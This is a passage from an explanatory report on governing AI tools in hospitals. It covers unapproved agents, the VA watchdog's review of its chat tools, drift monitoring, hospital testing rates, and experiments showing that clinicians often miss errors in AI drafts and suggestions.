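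The 72% in the headline counts organisations where this happens "at least sometimes", according to *Most health systems deploy AI tools without formal IT approval* (Gliadkovskaya, 2026). The figure seems too high to refer only to agents in use. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports from the same survey that 28% of organisations had agents in production and another 44% were piloting or testing them, which also adds up to 72%. Unless every one of those organisations had let in an agent without approval, some respondents must have been thinking of other AI tools, or of what their rules would allow.

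Someone outside IT may have approved a tool that IT did not. About 73% of leaders at organisations with a chief AI officer said staff could deploy agents without going through IT, perhaps because the AI officer approves them instead. Imprivata also benefits from alarming figures, since it sells a product for managing agents' access.

Other surveys point the same way, though they also come from companies with a commercial interest. Wolters Kluwer (2026) found that 40% of respondents had come across an unauthorised AI tool at work and nearly 20% had used one. TechTarget's *Healthcare embraces AI while facing an identity security gap* reports a survey by Semperis, an identity-security firm, in which about 66% of healthcare respondents said their organisations registered, authenticated and authorised AI identities. The remaining third presumably answered no or did not know.

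Help Net Security's *Healthcare can't govern the AI tools it hasn't found yet* (2026) describes a survey by Paubox, an email-security vendor, about the scripts and automations that staff build with AI coding assistants. Nearly nine in ten leaders said security or compliance staff always or usually review such code before it handles patient data. Yet seven in ten had found an AI-built tool handling patient data without IT or security knowing. These findings can both be true because reviewers see only the code that someone submits.

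Two physicians writing in Chief Healthcare Executive explain why staff go around the rules. In their example, a resident suspects that patients have been waiting longer for antibiotics since a change in triage. Getting the data through official channels takes weeks, so she exports a dataset to a consumer AI tool and has a graph in minutes. The physicians argue that a ban would only hide this practice, and that hospitals should offer an approved workspace that is easier to use than the consumer tool.

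A hospital can also connect its inventory to its access controls. Sean Kelly, an Imprivata executive, told Bettelheim that agents should have credentials that allow a task only for a specified time. If an agent's credentials expired on its review date, a forgotten agent would stop working. Expiring credentials wouldn't stop tools that don't need access to the hospital's records, like the transcription agent that joined an Ontario physicians' meeting through a recurring calendar invitation.

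### The chat tools at Veterans Affairs

A tool can have official approval and still get very little oversight. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for veterans, gives staff two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, that they may use with patient information. VA's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (OIG), began reviewing the tools in October 2025. It published an early warning, *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, in January 2026 and the full report, *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use*, that June.

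VA could not measure how much clinicians used the tools for patient care, but interest was high. A discussion site for VA GPT had nearly 11,000 active users in 90 days. Staff had also used an internal app to share 135 prompts (the instructions a user gives a chat tool). The inspectors classed 79 of these as clinical, including 56 for writing notes and 17 for summarising care. VA offered tips on writing prompts but did not select or test prompts centrally.

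The wording of a prompt can affect how often a tool makes mistakes. The inspectors cite Asgari and colleagues, who found that an AI system invented content in 1.5% of the sentences in clinical notes. The researchers judged 44% of these inventions, or about one per 150 sentences, serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them.

VA was much more careful with an ambient scribe it was piloting at the same time. It classed the scribe as "high-impact", a federal category for AI that can be a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on health or safety. The classification required testing before launch, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, staff training, human oversight, user feedback and a way to appeal.

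VA did not classify the chat tools as high-impact, so these requirements did not apply to them. Yet a clinician could paste a visit transcript into a chat tool and get a draft note much like the scribe's. VA's AI leaders compared the chat tools to search engines. The inspectors rejected the comparison because chat tools, unlike search engines, write new text that a clinician can copy into the record.

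The leaders who introduced the chat tools had not coordinated with VA's National Center for Patient Safety. The centre's AI lead recalled only one meeting about AI with the digital health office. In 2025 the centre had asked for an AI category in the incident-reporting system that VA shares with the military, but no decision followed. The inspectors searched the system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI. This is weak evidence of how many errors the tools caused, because VA could not identify the notes the tools had written.

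VA's approach had some justification. An approved chat tool is safer for patients' data than a consumer one, and a 2025 White House memorandum told agencies to remove bureaucratic requirements that hold back innovation. One VA leader described the aim as pushing risk management down to "the lowest reasonable level". But the memorandum also required safeguards in proportion to the risk. Nextgov's *VA's AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* reports that, after the January warning, a VA official said clinicians use AI only as a support tool and staff always make the decisions. That leaves the individual clinician as the main safeguard.

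VA's public inventory for 2025 had 367 AI uses, up from 227 the year before, and classed 215 of them as high-impact. But a general chat tool can have hundreds of uses, and the risk depends on what a clinician asks it to do. An inventory that classifies such a tool once, by its general purpose, will miss the riskier uses.

The inspectors made three recommendations to the head of VA's health system:

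- Review how staff use the chat tools, define which clinical uses are permissible and who oversees them, and plan how to reduce the risks.
- Evaluate whether the safeguards for tools such as the scribe should also apply to chat tools in clinical use.
- Make AI risks part of existing patient-safety programmes and train staff to recognise and report AI-related events.

VA agreed with the first recommendation "in principle" and with the other two outright, and set April 2027 as the target date for all three. It promised guidance covering tests before deployment, continued monitoring and penalties for inappropriate use. By the June report, it had added a patient-safety representative to an AI assessment committee, and the safety centre was working with the military on an AI category for incident reports. VA's response does not suspend clinical use of the chat tools in the meantime.

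### Monitoring a tool after launch

Suppose the booking agent is in the inventory and its owner now has to check its work each month. She needs a measure that would catch the errors that matter. The number of appointments booked is easy to count, but it includes bookings at the wrong clinic. AHA reports that a summarising tool at Intermountain Health turned a nurse's note about housekeeping staff preparing a room into a statement that the care team had "cleaned the patient". If the tool were judged by the number of summaries completed, that one would have counted as a success.

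The owner also needs a baseline. If clerks got 91% of bookings right in the month before launch, she can use that figure to decide whether the agent is worth having. She should compare later months with the 94% that the agent achieved in its first 500 orders.

Each month, someone then draws 100 follow-up orders at random and checks what became of them. The sample has to come from the physicians' orders, because an order that the agent overlooked leaves no booking to check. The checker should grade the agent's original booking, which the audit log preserves. If ward clerks have corrected bad bookings, the clinic calendar will make the agent look more accurate than it is.

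The monthly sample is meant to detect drift, a change in a tool's performance after deployment caused by changes in patients, practice or software. A clinic might move, physicians might word their orders differently, or the vendor might replace the underlying model. The software keeps running in all these cases, so the only sign may be a change in the error count, which also varies by chance. If the agent's true accuracy is still 94%, a sample of 100 will contain six errors on average, but ten or more about one month in 13.

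The stopping rule therefore calls for an investigation only at 12 or more errors, which chance alone would produce about once in five years. However, this makes small declines slower to detect. If accuracy slips to 90%, only about 30% of monthly samples will reach that threshold, and the owner will wait more than three months on average for a signal. A fall to 80% would almost certainly trigger an investigation in the first month.

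To find the cause, the owner can rerun a fixed set of test cases. The physicians in Chief Healthcare Executive recommend that a tool pass tests with known answers before anyone uses it on real patients' data. If the agent now fails cases it passed at launch, the software has probably changed. If it still passes them all, the owner should look for a change in the clinics, the patients or the way physicians write orders.

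The owner can respond to errors without withdrawing the agent. If the errors all involve one clinic, she can exclude that clinic. She can also go back to the previous version, or restrict the agent to proposing bookings for a clerk to approve. Each option needs someone with the authority to use it, and the last also needs clerks with time to review the bookings.

### Why a useful alert can look inaccurate

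Booking errors are fairly easy to count because the agent's choice doesn't change which clinic is right. Alerts about deteriorating patients are harder to evaluate because staff respond by trying to prevent the deterioration the model predicted. When they succeed, the alert looks like a false alarm in the record because no deterioration follows it.

In the hypothetical hospital described earlier, 65 of 1,000 inpatients will deteriorate, and the model flags 180 patients, including 22 of the 65. Suppose the hospital now has enough staff to see all 180, and these staff prevent deterioration in half of the 22.

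| | Nobody acts on the alerts | Staff prevent half of the flagged cases |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 22 of 180 (12%) | 11 of 180 (6%) |
| Deteriorating patients whom the model flagged | 22 of 65 (34%) | 11 of 54 (20%) |
| All patients who deteriorate | 65 | 54 |

The model has not changed and 11 patients are better off, but both measures of accuracy are much worse. If staff prevented all 22 cases, every alert would look like a false alarm. A hospital that relied on these figures might switch off a tool that was working. If the vendor retrained the model on these records, it could learn that such patients are at low risk and stop flagging them.

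Drift could also produce the 6%. The first row would look the same if the model had got worse and now flagged only 11 of the 65 deteriorations. Unlike drift, prevention lowers the total number of deteriorations, so that total should distinguish the two explanations. But a count of about 65 commonly varies by about eight from one period to the next, so a single fall to 54 could be chance. The hospital would need data from several periods, and would have to rule out other causes such as healthier patients or a better night team.

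Staff's reactions to a model's alerts can also make the model look more accurate than it is. Suppose a hospital counts a patient as having sepsis if a physician orders blood cultures and antibiotics. A sepsis alert may prompt a cautious physician to order both for a patient who has only a viral infection, and the hospital will then count the alert as correct.

Running the model silently before launch avoids these problems because nobody can react to its alerts. This gives a clean baseline but can't detect later drift. After launch, the hospital could withhold a small random share of the alerts and compare outcomes, but clinicians who believe the alerts help would reasonably object. A less controversial method compares patients just above the alert threshold with those just below it, who have similar risks but set off no alert. It needs many patients near the threshold. A reviewer can also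 read a sample of charts and judge whether the flagged patients needed the care they received, though this takes clinical time and some guesswork.

### What hospitals actually test

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, the ONC brief by Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), reports how many hospitals with predictive AI had evaluated it on their own data in 2024. These national figures come from the same hospital survey as the earlier adoption figures.

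| Type of evaluation | At least some models | All or most models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 79% | 58% |

Bias here means a difference in performance between groups of patients, such as more false alarms for one race than another. The share of hospitals that tested all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 63% in 2023, and the share that tested them for bias rose from 44%. Some sources, such as *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* by Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen, still cite lower figures of 61% and 44%, which come from the 2023 survey.

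In 2024, 15% of hospitals did not know whether they had tested their AI tools for accuracy, 21% did not know whether they had tested for bias, and 18% did not know whether they monitored the tools. The survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's health IT, typically the chief information officer. If that person doesn't know, the hospital probably has no inventory where they could look it up.

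In 2024, only 41% of independent hospitals with predictive AI had tested all or most of their models for accuracy, compared with 76% of hospitals in larger systems. The shares were 31% and 62% for bias testing, and 38% and 62% for monitoring. The gap in accuracy testing had widened since 2023 because testing increased in the larger systems but not in independent hospitals. An analysis of the 2023 survey, reported by Healthcare Dive, linked local testing to money and technical expertise.

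Even the better figures may be too high. Hospitals reported on themselves, about half of those surveyed responded, and the question did not cover how rigorous a test was or when anyone last repeated it. It was also limited to predictive models, so a hospital could have tested all of them without ever checking its ambient scribe.

The main US guidance comes from the Joint Commission, which accredits most hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health organisations and technology companies. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* (September 2025) has seven parts: governance, privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, confidential reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and training. For monitoring, it recommends that hospitals first consider how close a tool is to decisions about patients and what could go wrong if it performs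 poorly. Tools that drive clinical decisions need frequent checks, while administrative and documentation tools need only periodic ones.

This guidance is sensible, but it doesn't specify a sample size or how far performance may fall before a hospital must act. The line between documentation and clinical decisions is also less clear than the guidance suggests, since the next physician may base a treatment on what a scribe wrote. Palmieri and colleagues note that the Joint Commission has not made the guidance a condition of accreditation, although courts may consider it when deciding what reasonable care requires.

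On 1 June, Joint Commission (2026) launched a voluntary certification based on this work. It certifies how a hospital manages AI and does not validate any tool. Hackensack Meridian Health in New Jersey was the first health system to earn it, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hackensack Meridian 1st system to earn Joint Commission AI certification*. TechTarget's *Inside Hackensack Meridian's first-in-nation Joint Commission AI certification* says the system has 18 hospitals and already had a series of AI committees.

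A contractor, BENZAIT, helped the first certified system prepare. Biz New Orleans' *BENZAIT Powers Nation's 1st Healthcare AI Certification* reports that certification took three weeks, but that the framework behind it had been in use for four years. The system still had to update its procedures for monitoring tools and reporting safety problems before the review. Its older framework focused on evaluating tools before purchase, with a risk assessment across 12 areas.

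### The cost for small hospitals

Palmieri and colleagues consider continuous monitoring one of the most resource-intensive parts of the guidance, and point out that nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds. They don't estimate its cost, but a rough calculation of staff time shows why an organization's size matters. If checking a booking takes three minutes, a monthly sample of 100 takes five hours. If every tool needed the same, CommonSpirit's 260 tools would take 1,300 hours a month, the work of about eight full-time staff, or less than nine hours for each of its 150 hospitals. An independent hospital with ten tools would need 50 hours a month.

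Checking every interaction takes far more staff time. WellSpan Health, a nine-hospital system that mainly serves rural and small communities, has an AI phone assistant that handles over 140,000 patient calls a month. AHA reports that people review every interaction before the assistant gets more autonomy. At one minute a call, this review would take over 2,300 hours a month, the work of about 15 full-time staff.

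Small hospitals also have too few patients to measure the performance of some tools reliably. At the sepsis rates that Wong and colleagues found in four health systems, a hospital with 60 admissions a month would see 13 to 46 sepsis cases a year. With so few cases, a model could get noticeably worse long before the hospital could detect it. Combining data with other hospitals that use the same model would solve this, but more staff time wouldn't.

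Palmieri and colleagues question whether thousands of hospitals should each do this work separately. They argue that hospitals can rely on state licensing agencies for part of the work of checking physicians' competence, but no such agency exists for AI. CHAI proposed a network of private laboratories to vet tools on hospitals' behalf. The Trump administration opposes the idea, and critics worry that a coalition with so many industry members could favour the dominant vendors. Central testing would avoid much duplicated effort, but it can't detect drift with a local cause, such as a clinic that has moved.

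The certification is meant for small rural clinics as well as major systems, according to *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?* (Olsen, 2026). It is not yet clear whether small clinics can afford the preparation. The joint guidance is more immediately useful to small hospitals because it lets them give the work to an existing quality or patient-safety committee and contract with the vendor for monitoring. The contract could require notice of every update, audit logs that the hospital can export, and a way to return to the previous version.

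A vendor that monitors its own product has a reason to grade it leniently. A hospital with little time could ask for the vendor's graded cases and regrade 20 of them each month, which would take an hour at three minutes a case. It could also rerun its known-answer tests after each update. At an hour per tool, a hospital with ten tools would need ten hours a month instead of 50. The hospital would catch a sudden failure but could easily miss a slow decline.

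## Whether clinicians catch AI errors

Monthly samples reveal an AI tool's errors only after they happen. Hospitals mostly rely on the clinician who reviews the output to stop an error before it reaches a patient. As AHRQ points out, this assumes that people review effectively and consistently, which isn't always true.

### The argument for clinician review

The case for review assumes that the reviewer sees the AI's output before it takes effect, has time to check it, knows enough to recognise an error, forms a judgment without being swayed by the output, and can stop the output. When all five assumptions hold for an output, a clinician will nearly always catch a serious error, so the disagreement is about how often they hold.

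If each of the five premises held for 90% of outputs, independently of the others, all five would hold for only 59% (0.9^5). In practice the failures cluster, because clinicians on a busy shift have less time and less attention. Review would then be more reliable than this on quiet shifts and much less reliable on busy ones.

The four conditions for effective human judgment that Duke Health summarised come from a commentary by Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen. The table matches these conditions to the premises and gives an example of how each premise could fail in the case of the discharge sheet that told a patient to take methotrexate daily instead of weekly.

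| Premise | Matching condition | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer sees the output first | Practical ability to intervene | The software sends the sheet to the patient's phone before anyone signs it |
| The reviewer has time | Time | The physician has forty seconds for each document |
| The reviewer knows enough | Knowledge | The junior doctor has never prescribed methotrexate for arthritis |
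| The output does not sway the reviewer | None | Every other dose is right, so the doctor assumes this one is too |
| The reviewer can stop the output | Authority and practical ability to intervene | The discharge nurse notices the error but may not change the sheet |

The premise about independent judgment doesn't clearly match any of the four conditions in *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* (Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues, 2026). The closest is "cognitive space", which is broader than time. But a rested reviewer with plenty of time can still accept a wrong answer because it is fluent and plausible. Most experiments on clinician review test the premise about independent judgment.

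### How many errors get through

The number of errors that get past review depends on the tool as well as the reviewer:

errors reaching patients = outputs × error rate × (1 − detection rate)

Suppose a tool writes 1,000 drafts, 5% of them contain an error, and reviewers catch 30% of the errors. Of the 50 errors, 35 reach patients. A better version of the tool makes an error in only 2% of drafts. Reviewers now rarely see a mistake, pay less attention and catch only 10%. Of the 20 errors, 18 reach patients. Patients are safer even though reviewers catch a much smaller share of the errors. Even if reviewers caught none of the 20, fewer errors would reach patients than with the first version.

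A falling detection rate is therefore not enough reason to reject a better tool, but heavier use or more serious errors could cancel the gain. If the hospital uses the new version for 2,000 drafts instead of 1,000, 36 errors will reach patients, compared with 35 under the old version. However, clinicians would otherwise have written the extra 1,000 replies themselves, with some errors of their own. The formula also counts every error equally. If most of the old version's 35 errors were misspelled names and most of the new version's 18 were missed emergencies, patients could be worse off with the new version.

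How often clinicians catch AI errors depends partly on whether they and the tool tend to get the same cases wrong. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that this overlap decides whether a second reader adds any safety. Suppose a model gets 50 of 1,000 diagnoses wrong, and a clinician working alone would get 100 wrong. If their errors are unrelated, the clinician would also misdiagnose five of those 50 cases, and could correct the other 45. If they tend to get the same unusual cases wrong, the clinician could misdiagnose all 50 and correct none. Each one's overall accuracy is the same in both situations, so a hospital has to compare their errors case by case to know which situation it is in.

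Clinicians tend to consult AI about problems that are complex or outside their expertise, when they are least able to judge the answer. *The arc of uncertainty across clinicians' interactions with AI* (Hunton, The and Ilgen, 2026) describes a trainee emergency doctor whose young patient has had weeks of fevers, a rash and pains that move between joints. The trainee has never seen anything like it, and so asks an AI tool. A colleague might have shown doubt or asked a follow-up question, but a confident written answer can make the trainee feel that the problem is settled.

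### Twenty physicians and four faulty drafts

The best-known experiment on everyday review used drafted replies to patients. Biro and colleagues recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 sites of a hospital system in the Baltimore–Washington area, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. The physicians read 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, edited the replies as they saw fit and "sent" them. Four of the drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes:

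- A typing error in the name of a drug.
- Outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination.
- A failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- A reply about stomach viruses to a message describing a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

Epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to correct each error. The average physician missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one corrected all four. Five flagged the problem in the reply about the sick child.

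For each faulty draft, seven to nine physicians (35% to 45%) sent it without edits. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four must have edited the draft but left the error in place. A hospital that treats edits as proof of careful review would have counted those physicians as careful.

Afterwards, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use. Most of the 18 drafts had no errors, and Biro and colleagues suspect that this reliability made the physicians less vigilant. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not vary the share of faulty drafts, so the experiment can't confirm it.

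The experiment also had no group of physicians who wrote their replies from scratch. Those physicians would have had to read the message about the child closely enough to compose an answer, and might then have thought of ketoacidosis. But a tired physician could also miss it without a draft. The study is good evidence that physicians leave many errors in AI drafts, but it doesn't show how many of those errors they would have made on their own.

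### Wrong advice on a diagnosis

Radiologists did even worse in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls it the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a finding is. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

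| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped considerably, but even very experienced radiologists gave the wrong category more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. They had the image in front of them and presumably knew how to read it, so missing knowledge is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

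*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues in Pakistan ran from June to August 2025. The 44 physicians in the trial had completed 20 hours of training in how language models work and how to evaluate their output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) and conventional resources but did not have to. The researchers gave a random half of the physicians the original recommendations. For the other half, they inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

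Reviewers who did not know which group a physician was in scored the reasoning behind each diagnosis. Physicians given sound advice averaged 84.9% and those given partly wrong advice averaged 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with partly wrong advice.

These averages understate the effect of wrong advice, because only half of the second group's cases included it. If that group did as well as the first on the three cases with sound advice, it got only about 62% of the other three right. About 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so some of the correct answers on those three cases may have come from physicians who never saw the wrong advice.

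Physicians in the trial were still susceptible to wrong AI advice after training. The trial can't show whether training helped, because all of them received it. It also compared physicians given wrong advice with physicians given right advice, and had no group without AI. Part of the 14-point difference could therefore be a benefit from right advice rather than harm from wrong advice.

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a trial published in 2024 that did include physicians without AI. In it, 50 physicians worked through up to six written cases, and those using only conventional resources had a median score of 74%. The Pakistani physicians who received partly wrong advice had a similar score, 73.3%, but the two trials used different physicians and cases, so the match may be a coincidence.

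### Warnings and confidence signals

If reviewers trust an AI tool too much, a hospital could try warning them when to be careful. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, with 72 AI-trained physicians and a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. The physicians again had six written cases with optional recommendations, but this time both groups got deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of them.

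A random half of the physicians also got two kinds of warning. The first told them how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, so they would know roughly what to expect. The second appeared with each case and showed a numerical accuracy rating and a red, yellow or green light. The researchers produced it by averaging the ratings of three language models from different families.

According to the trial's abstract on Sciety, the physicians with warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The uncertainty range was 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the benefit could be large or barely noticeable. The trial tested both warnings together, so it can't separate their effects.

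The traffic light is probably more useful than the general warning, because it shows a busy physician where to look. A warning that a tool is sometimes wrong applies equally to every output, so acting on it means checking everything. But if the three models share ChatGPT's mistake, the light will be green beside a wrong diagnosis, and the physician will have even less reason to question it. The trial may have underestimated this risk because the researchers inserted the errors themselves, and other models may spot an inserted error more easily than one they would have made too.

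Other attempts to improve review have had mixed results. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites work by Umerenkov and colleagues in which adding an explanation to each diagnosis made physicians more likely to agree with it, although the explanations contained errors. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* cites a 2014 trial in which "cognitive forcing", a technique that makes people stop and reconsider their first answer, did not reduce diagnostic errors among medical students.

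Hospitals can also have clinicians record their own judgment before they see the AI's suggestion. Penda's clinical officers, for instance, enter their own diagnosis before AI Consult comments on it. This keeps the clinician's judgment at least partly independent, but it rules out most of the time savings because the clinician must do the full task first.

### From simulations to real wards

Simulations make errors much more common than they probably are in practice. In the experiments above, 22% of the drafted replies, 30% of the later mammogram suggestions and half of the recommendations in the set with inserted errors were wrong. Researchers need enough errors to study, and at a 2% error rate a physician would have to read an average of 50 drafts to find one. But someone who finds a mistake early in an experiment may become suspicious, while a physician who has approved hundreds of good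 drafts may have stopped looking. Simulations also leave out interruptions, night shifts and queues. For both reasons, clinicians could catch fewer errors in practice than in simulations.

On the other hand, physicians could catch more errors in practice than in the experiments, because they often know the patient, can walk to the bedside and have a stronger reason to be careful than study participants do. A pharmacist or nurse may also catch an error that the physician missed, and a patient may question an instruction that looks odd. None of the experiments measured how often an uncaught error would have harmed anyone.

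Evidence from practice is scarcer and mixed. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease, cites a study of electrocardiograms that software had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. If they rejected the rest, they caught about three-quarters of the errors, far more than Biro's physicians did. This may be because the tracing and the software's reading appear on the same page, so checking takes seconds.

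Clinicians may also be warier at work than in a simulation. In live pilots, they did not use most drafted replies, and *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that nearly all drafts needed edits before being sent. Still, Biro's experiment shows that a physician can edit a draft without noticing its errors.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a real-world randomised trial of a chatbot called PreA. The researchers checked for copying by testing whether a classifier could distinguish the notes of physicians who had PreA's help from those of physicians who did not. It did little better than chance, and the two groups' notes did not differ significantly in diagnosis, tests or treatment. The researchers consider this compelling evidence that physicians did not simply adopt the chatbot's output. It is good evidence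 against wholesale copying, but a comparison of overall patterns could easily miss a few cases in which a physician accepted a serious mistake.

*For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes from speech-recognition software from 63.6% to 7.8%. This is the most encouraging figure, and it shows that review can remove most errors under the right conditions. Dictation software mostly produces wrong words, which often look wrong on the page, and some hospitals pay trained transcriptionists to look for them. A physician checking a fluent AI-written note between patients has a harder task. The same review cites simulations in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note, which adds up to an hour and a half a day for 20 patients.

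### What general practitioners find in their notes

*Ambient AI in primary care* (Blease, Kharko and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,003 general practitioners (GPs) in the UK, carried out in August 2025. Of the 141 GPs who were using ambient scribes, about 86% saw more than 20 patients a day, 80% said the software cut their documentation time, and 55% rated its notes as better than standard ones.

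About 44% of them also found errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation, and 32% said errors occurred often or always. Roughly half considered the errors insignificant or minor, but 14% said the errors could have significant to critical implications. For a GP who sees 25 patients a day, an error rate of 10% to 30% would mean two to eight faulty notes daily.

In the survey by Blease and colleagues, only 57% of the users said they corrected errors often or almost always. The others may not have been careless, because a GP might sensibly leave a harmless mistake alone. The survey also counts only errors that GPs noticed, so when a GP reports few errors, the answers don't show whether the scribe is good or the GP is skimming the notes. The researchers recruited volunteers through an online network for doctors and did not check their answers against the notes, so the percentages may not apply to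 GPs in general.

The users most often attributed errors to consultations with several people in the room (38%), patients with complex histories (35%) and patients whose first language is not English (31%). Long histories and conversations through an interpreter also take more of the GP's time, so GPs may have the least time to check the notes that most need it. One GP complained that the software can "miss important bits". Such omissions are especially hard to catch because the reviewer has to notice what isn't on the page, though the GP attended the consultation and may remember what is missing.

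### What the reviewer cannot see

A reviewer who was not present may be unable to tell what an AI draft leaves out. Atiku and colleagues explore this problem in the discharge of newborn babies. Whether a baby is ready to go home depends on the medical record, but also on what nurses have seen at the bedside, what other professionals have concluded and how confident the parents are. Suppose an AI-drafted summary says that the parents have learned to give feeds through a tube. A night nurse has twice seen the father struggle with the tube, but has mentioned it only to a colleague. The chart records only the lesson, so a physician who checked the draft against it would find nothing wrong, however long they took.

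Atiku and colleagues call this kind of mismatch "oversight asymmetry". It occurs when a hospital expects a particular person to verify an AI output but that person lacks the time, knowledge or authority to do so. A serious lack of any one of these is enough. The concept is useful because a hospital can apply it to a named person and a specific task before anything goes wrong. It also explains why links from each sentence to its source in the chart may not help. They save time for a reviewer who can use them, but the physician can't use them to find something that nobody wrote down.

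The evidence behind the concept is thin. The researchers analysed 64 public Reddit discussions containing 2,848 comments, mostly from communities for nurses and other health workers. They did not observe any hospital using AI for newborn discharges, and they could not verify the commenters' identities or accounts. In four discussions about AI documentation, people said that the software sped up drafting but that they still checked and corrected the drafts, and some had to reconstruct clinical reasoning that the software had left out. The researchers present their conclusions as propositions for others to test.

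Some of the discussions described arrangements that worked, in which a nurse who couldn't make the final decision could still protect a patient if she had a reliable way to raise a concern with someone who could. In the feeding tube example, the physician doesn't need to know everything as long as the night nurse sees the draft, or someone asks her, before the family leaves.

### The Lancet critique and the best reply

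The strongest recent criticism of clinician review comes from Abulibdeh and colleagues, who argued in a June 2026 *Lancet* viewpoint that it is often symbolic because of time pressure and institutional constraints. They add that clinicians in many poorer countries have so many patients that it is unrealistic to expect one to be continuously available for oversight. They also raise two objections that don't depend on workload: AI can amplify existing inequities on an unprecedented scale, and a single reviewer, who is assumed to be neutral, may not notice harms to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups.

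Abulibdeh and colleagues propose treating AI as one input to a clinical discussion, giving communities the authority to suspend harmful systems, and shifting liability from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools.

Clinician review does catch errors. The physicians in Biro's study caught about a third, clinicians reviewing misread electrocardiograms apparently caught about three-quarters, and reviewers of dictated notes removed most of the serious errors. The trial of warnings suggests that better design can help clinicians catch more. Removing review would save staff time, but the errors clinicians now catch would go uncorrected unless another check caught them.

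Defenders also argue that critics should compare reviewed AI output with the care patients would otherwise get, which has plenty of errors too. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* cites an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable 795,000 people a year in the United States. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians who rated summaries of simulated primary care records found 11 inaccuracies in those written by AI and 12 in those written by clinicians. *AI Consilium* reports that, in meta-analyses from 2026, clinicians with help from a language model did better on average than those without it on several diagnostic measures, though the size of the benefit varied and the underlying studies had a substantial risk of bias. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), a web-based study, found that help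 from a language model made physicians more accurate but also led to false reliance on it.

This reply rebuts the claim that review is merely symbolic, but it does much less to answer the point about inequity. If an AI scribe makes more mistakes with patients who speak little English, a GP who sees two such patients a week will correct two notes and may never notice the pattern. To find it, someone has to compare errors across many patients and clinicians, which more careful review of individual outputs would not do. The average benefit in a meta-analysis doesn't rule out inequity either, because a tool can help most patients while making care worse for a minority.

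Some people think AI may perform better without a human reviewer. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists studies in which language models outperformed physicians at diagnosis, choosing tests and recommending treatment. In the 2024 trial of 50 physicians, those with a language model scored only two points higher than those without, while the model alone scored 16 points higher. The physicians evidently failed to use much of the good advice available to them.

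Reviewers who reject good output add errors that the formula above leaves out. Suppose the better tool makes 20 errors in 1,000 drafts and reviewers catch two of them. If they also wrongly change 1% of the 980 correct drafts, they add about ten errors, and about 28 reach patients, compared with 20 without review. This could happen with a very accurate tool, but the studies that favour AI alone mostly rely on written or simulated cases, in which someone has already gathered and organised the facts. On a ward, the clinician who examines the patient may have information the model lacks, like the physician who asked whether a nauseated woman could be pregnant.

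### Oversight beyond the individual reviewer

If one reviewer can't see patterns across patients, a hospital needs other people who can. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) offer a framework for dividing up this work in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. They define human oversight as deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening when necessary, and they judge its effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely or less severe. Under this definition, signing a document counts as effective oversight only if it reduces harm.

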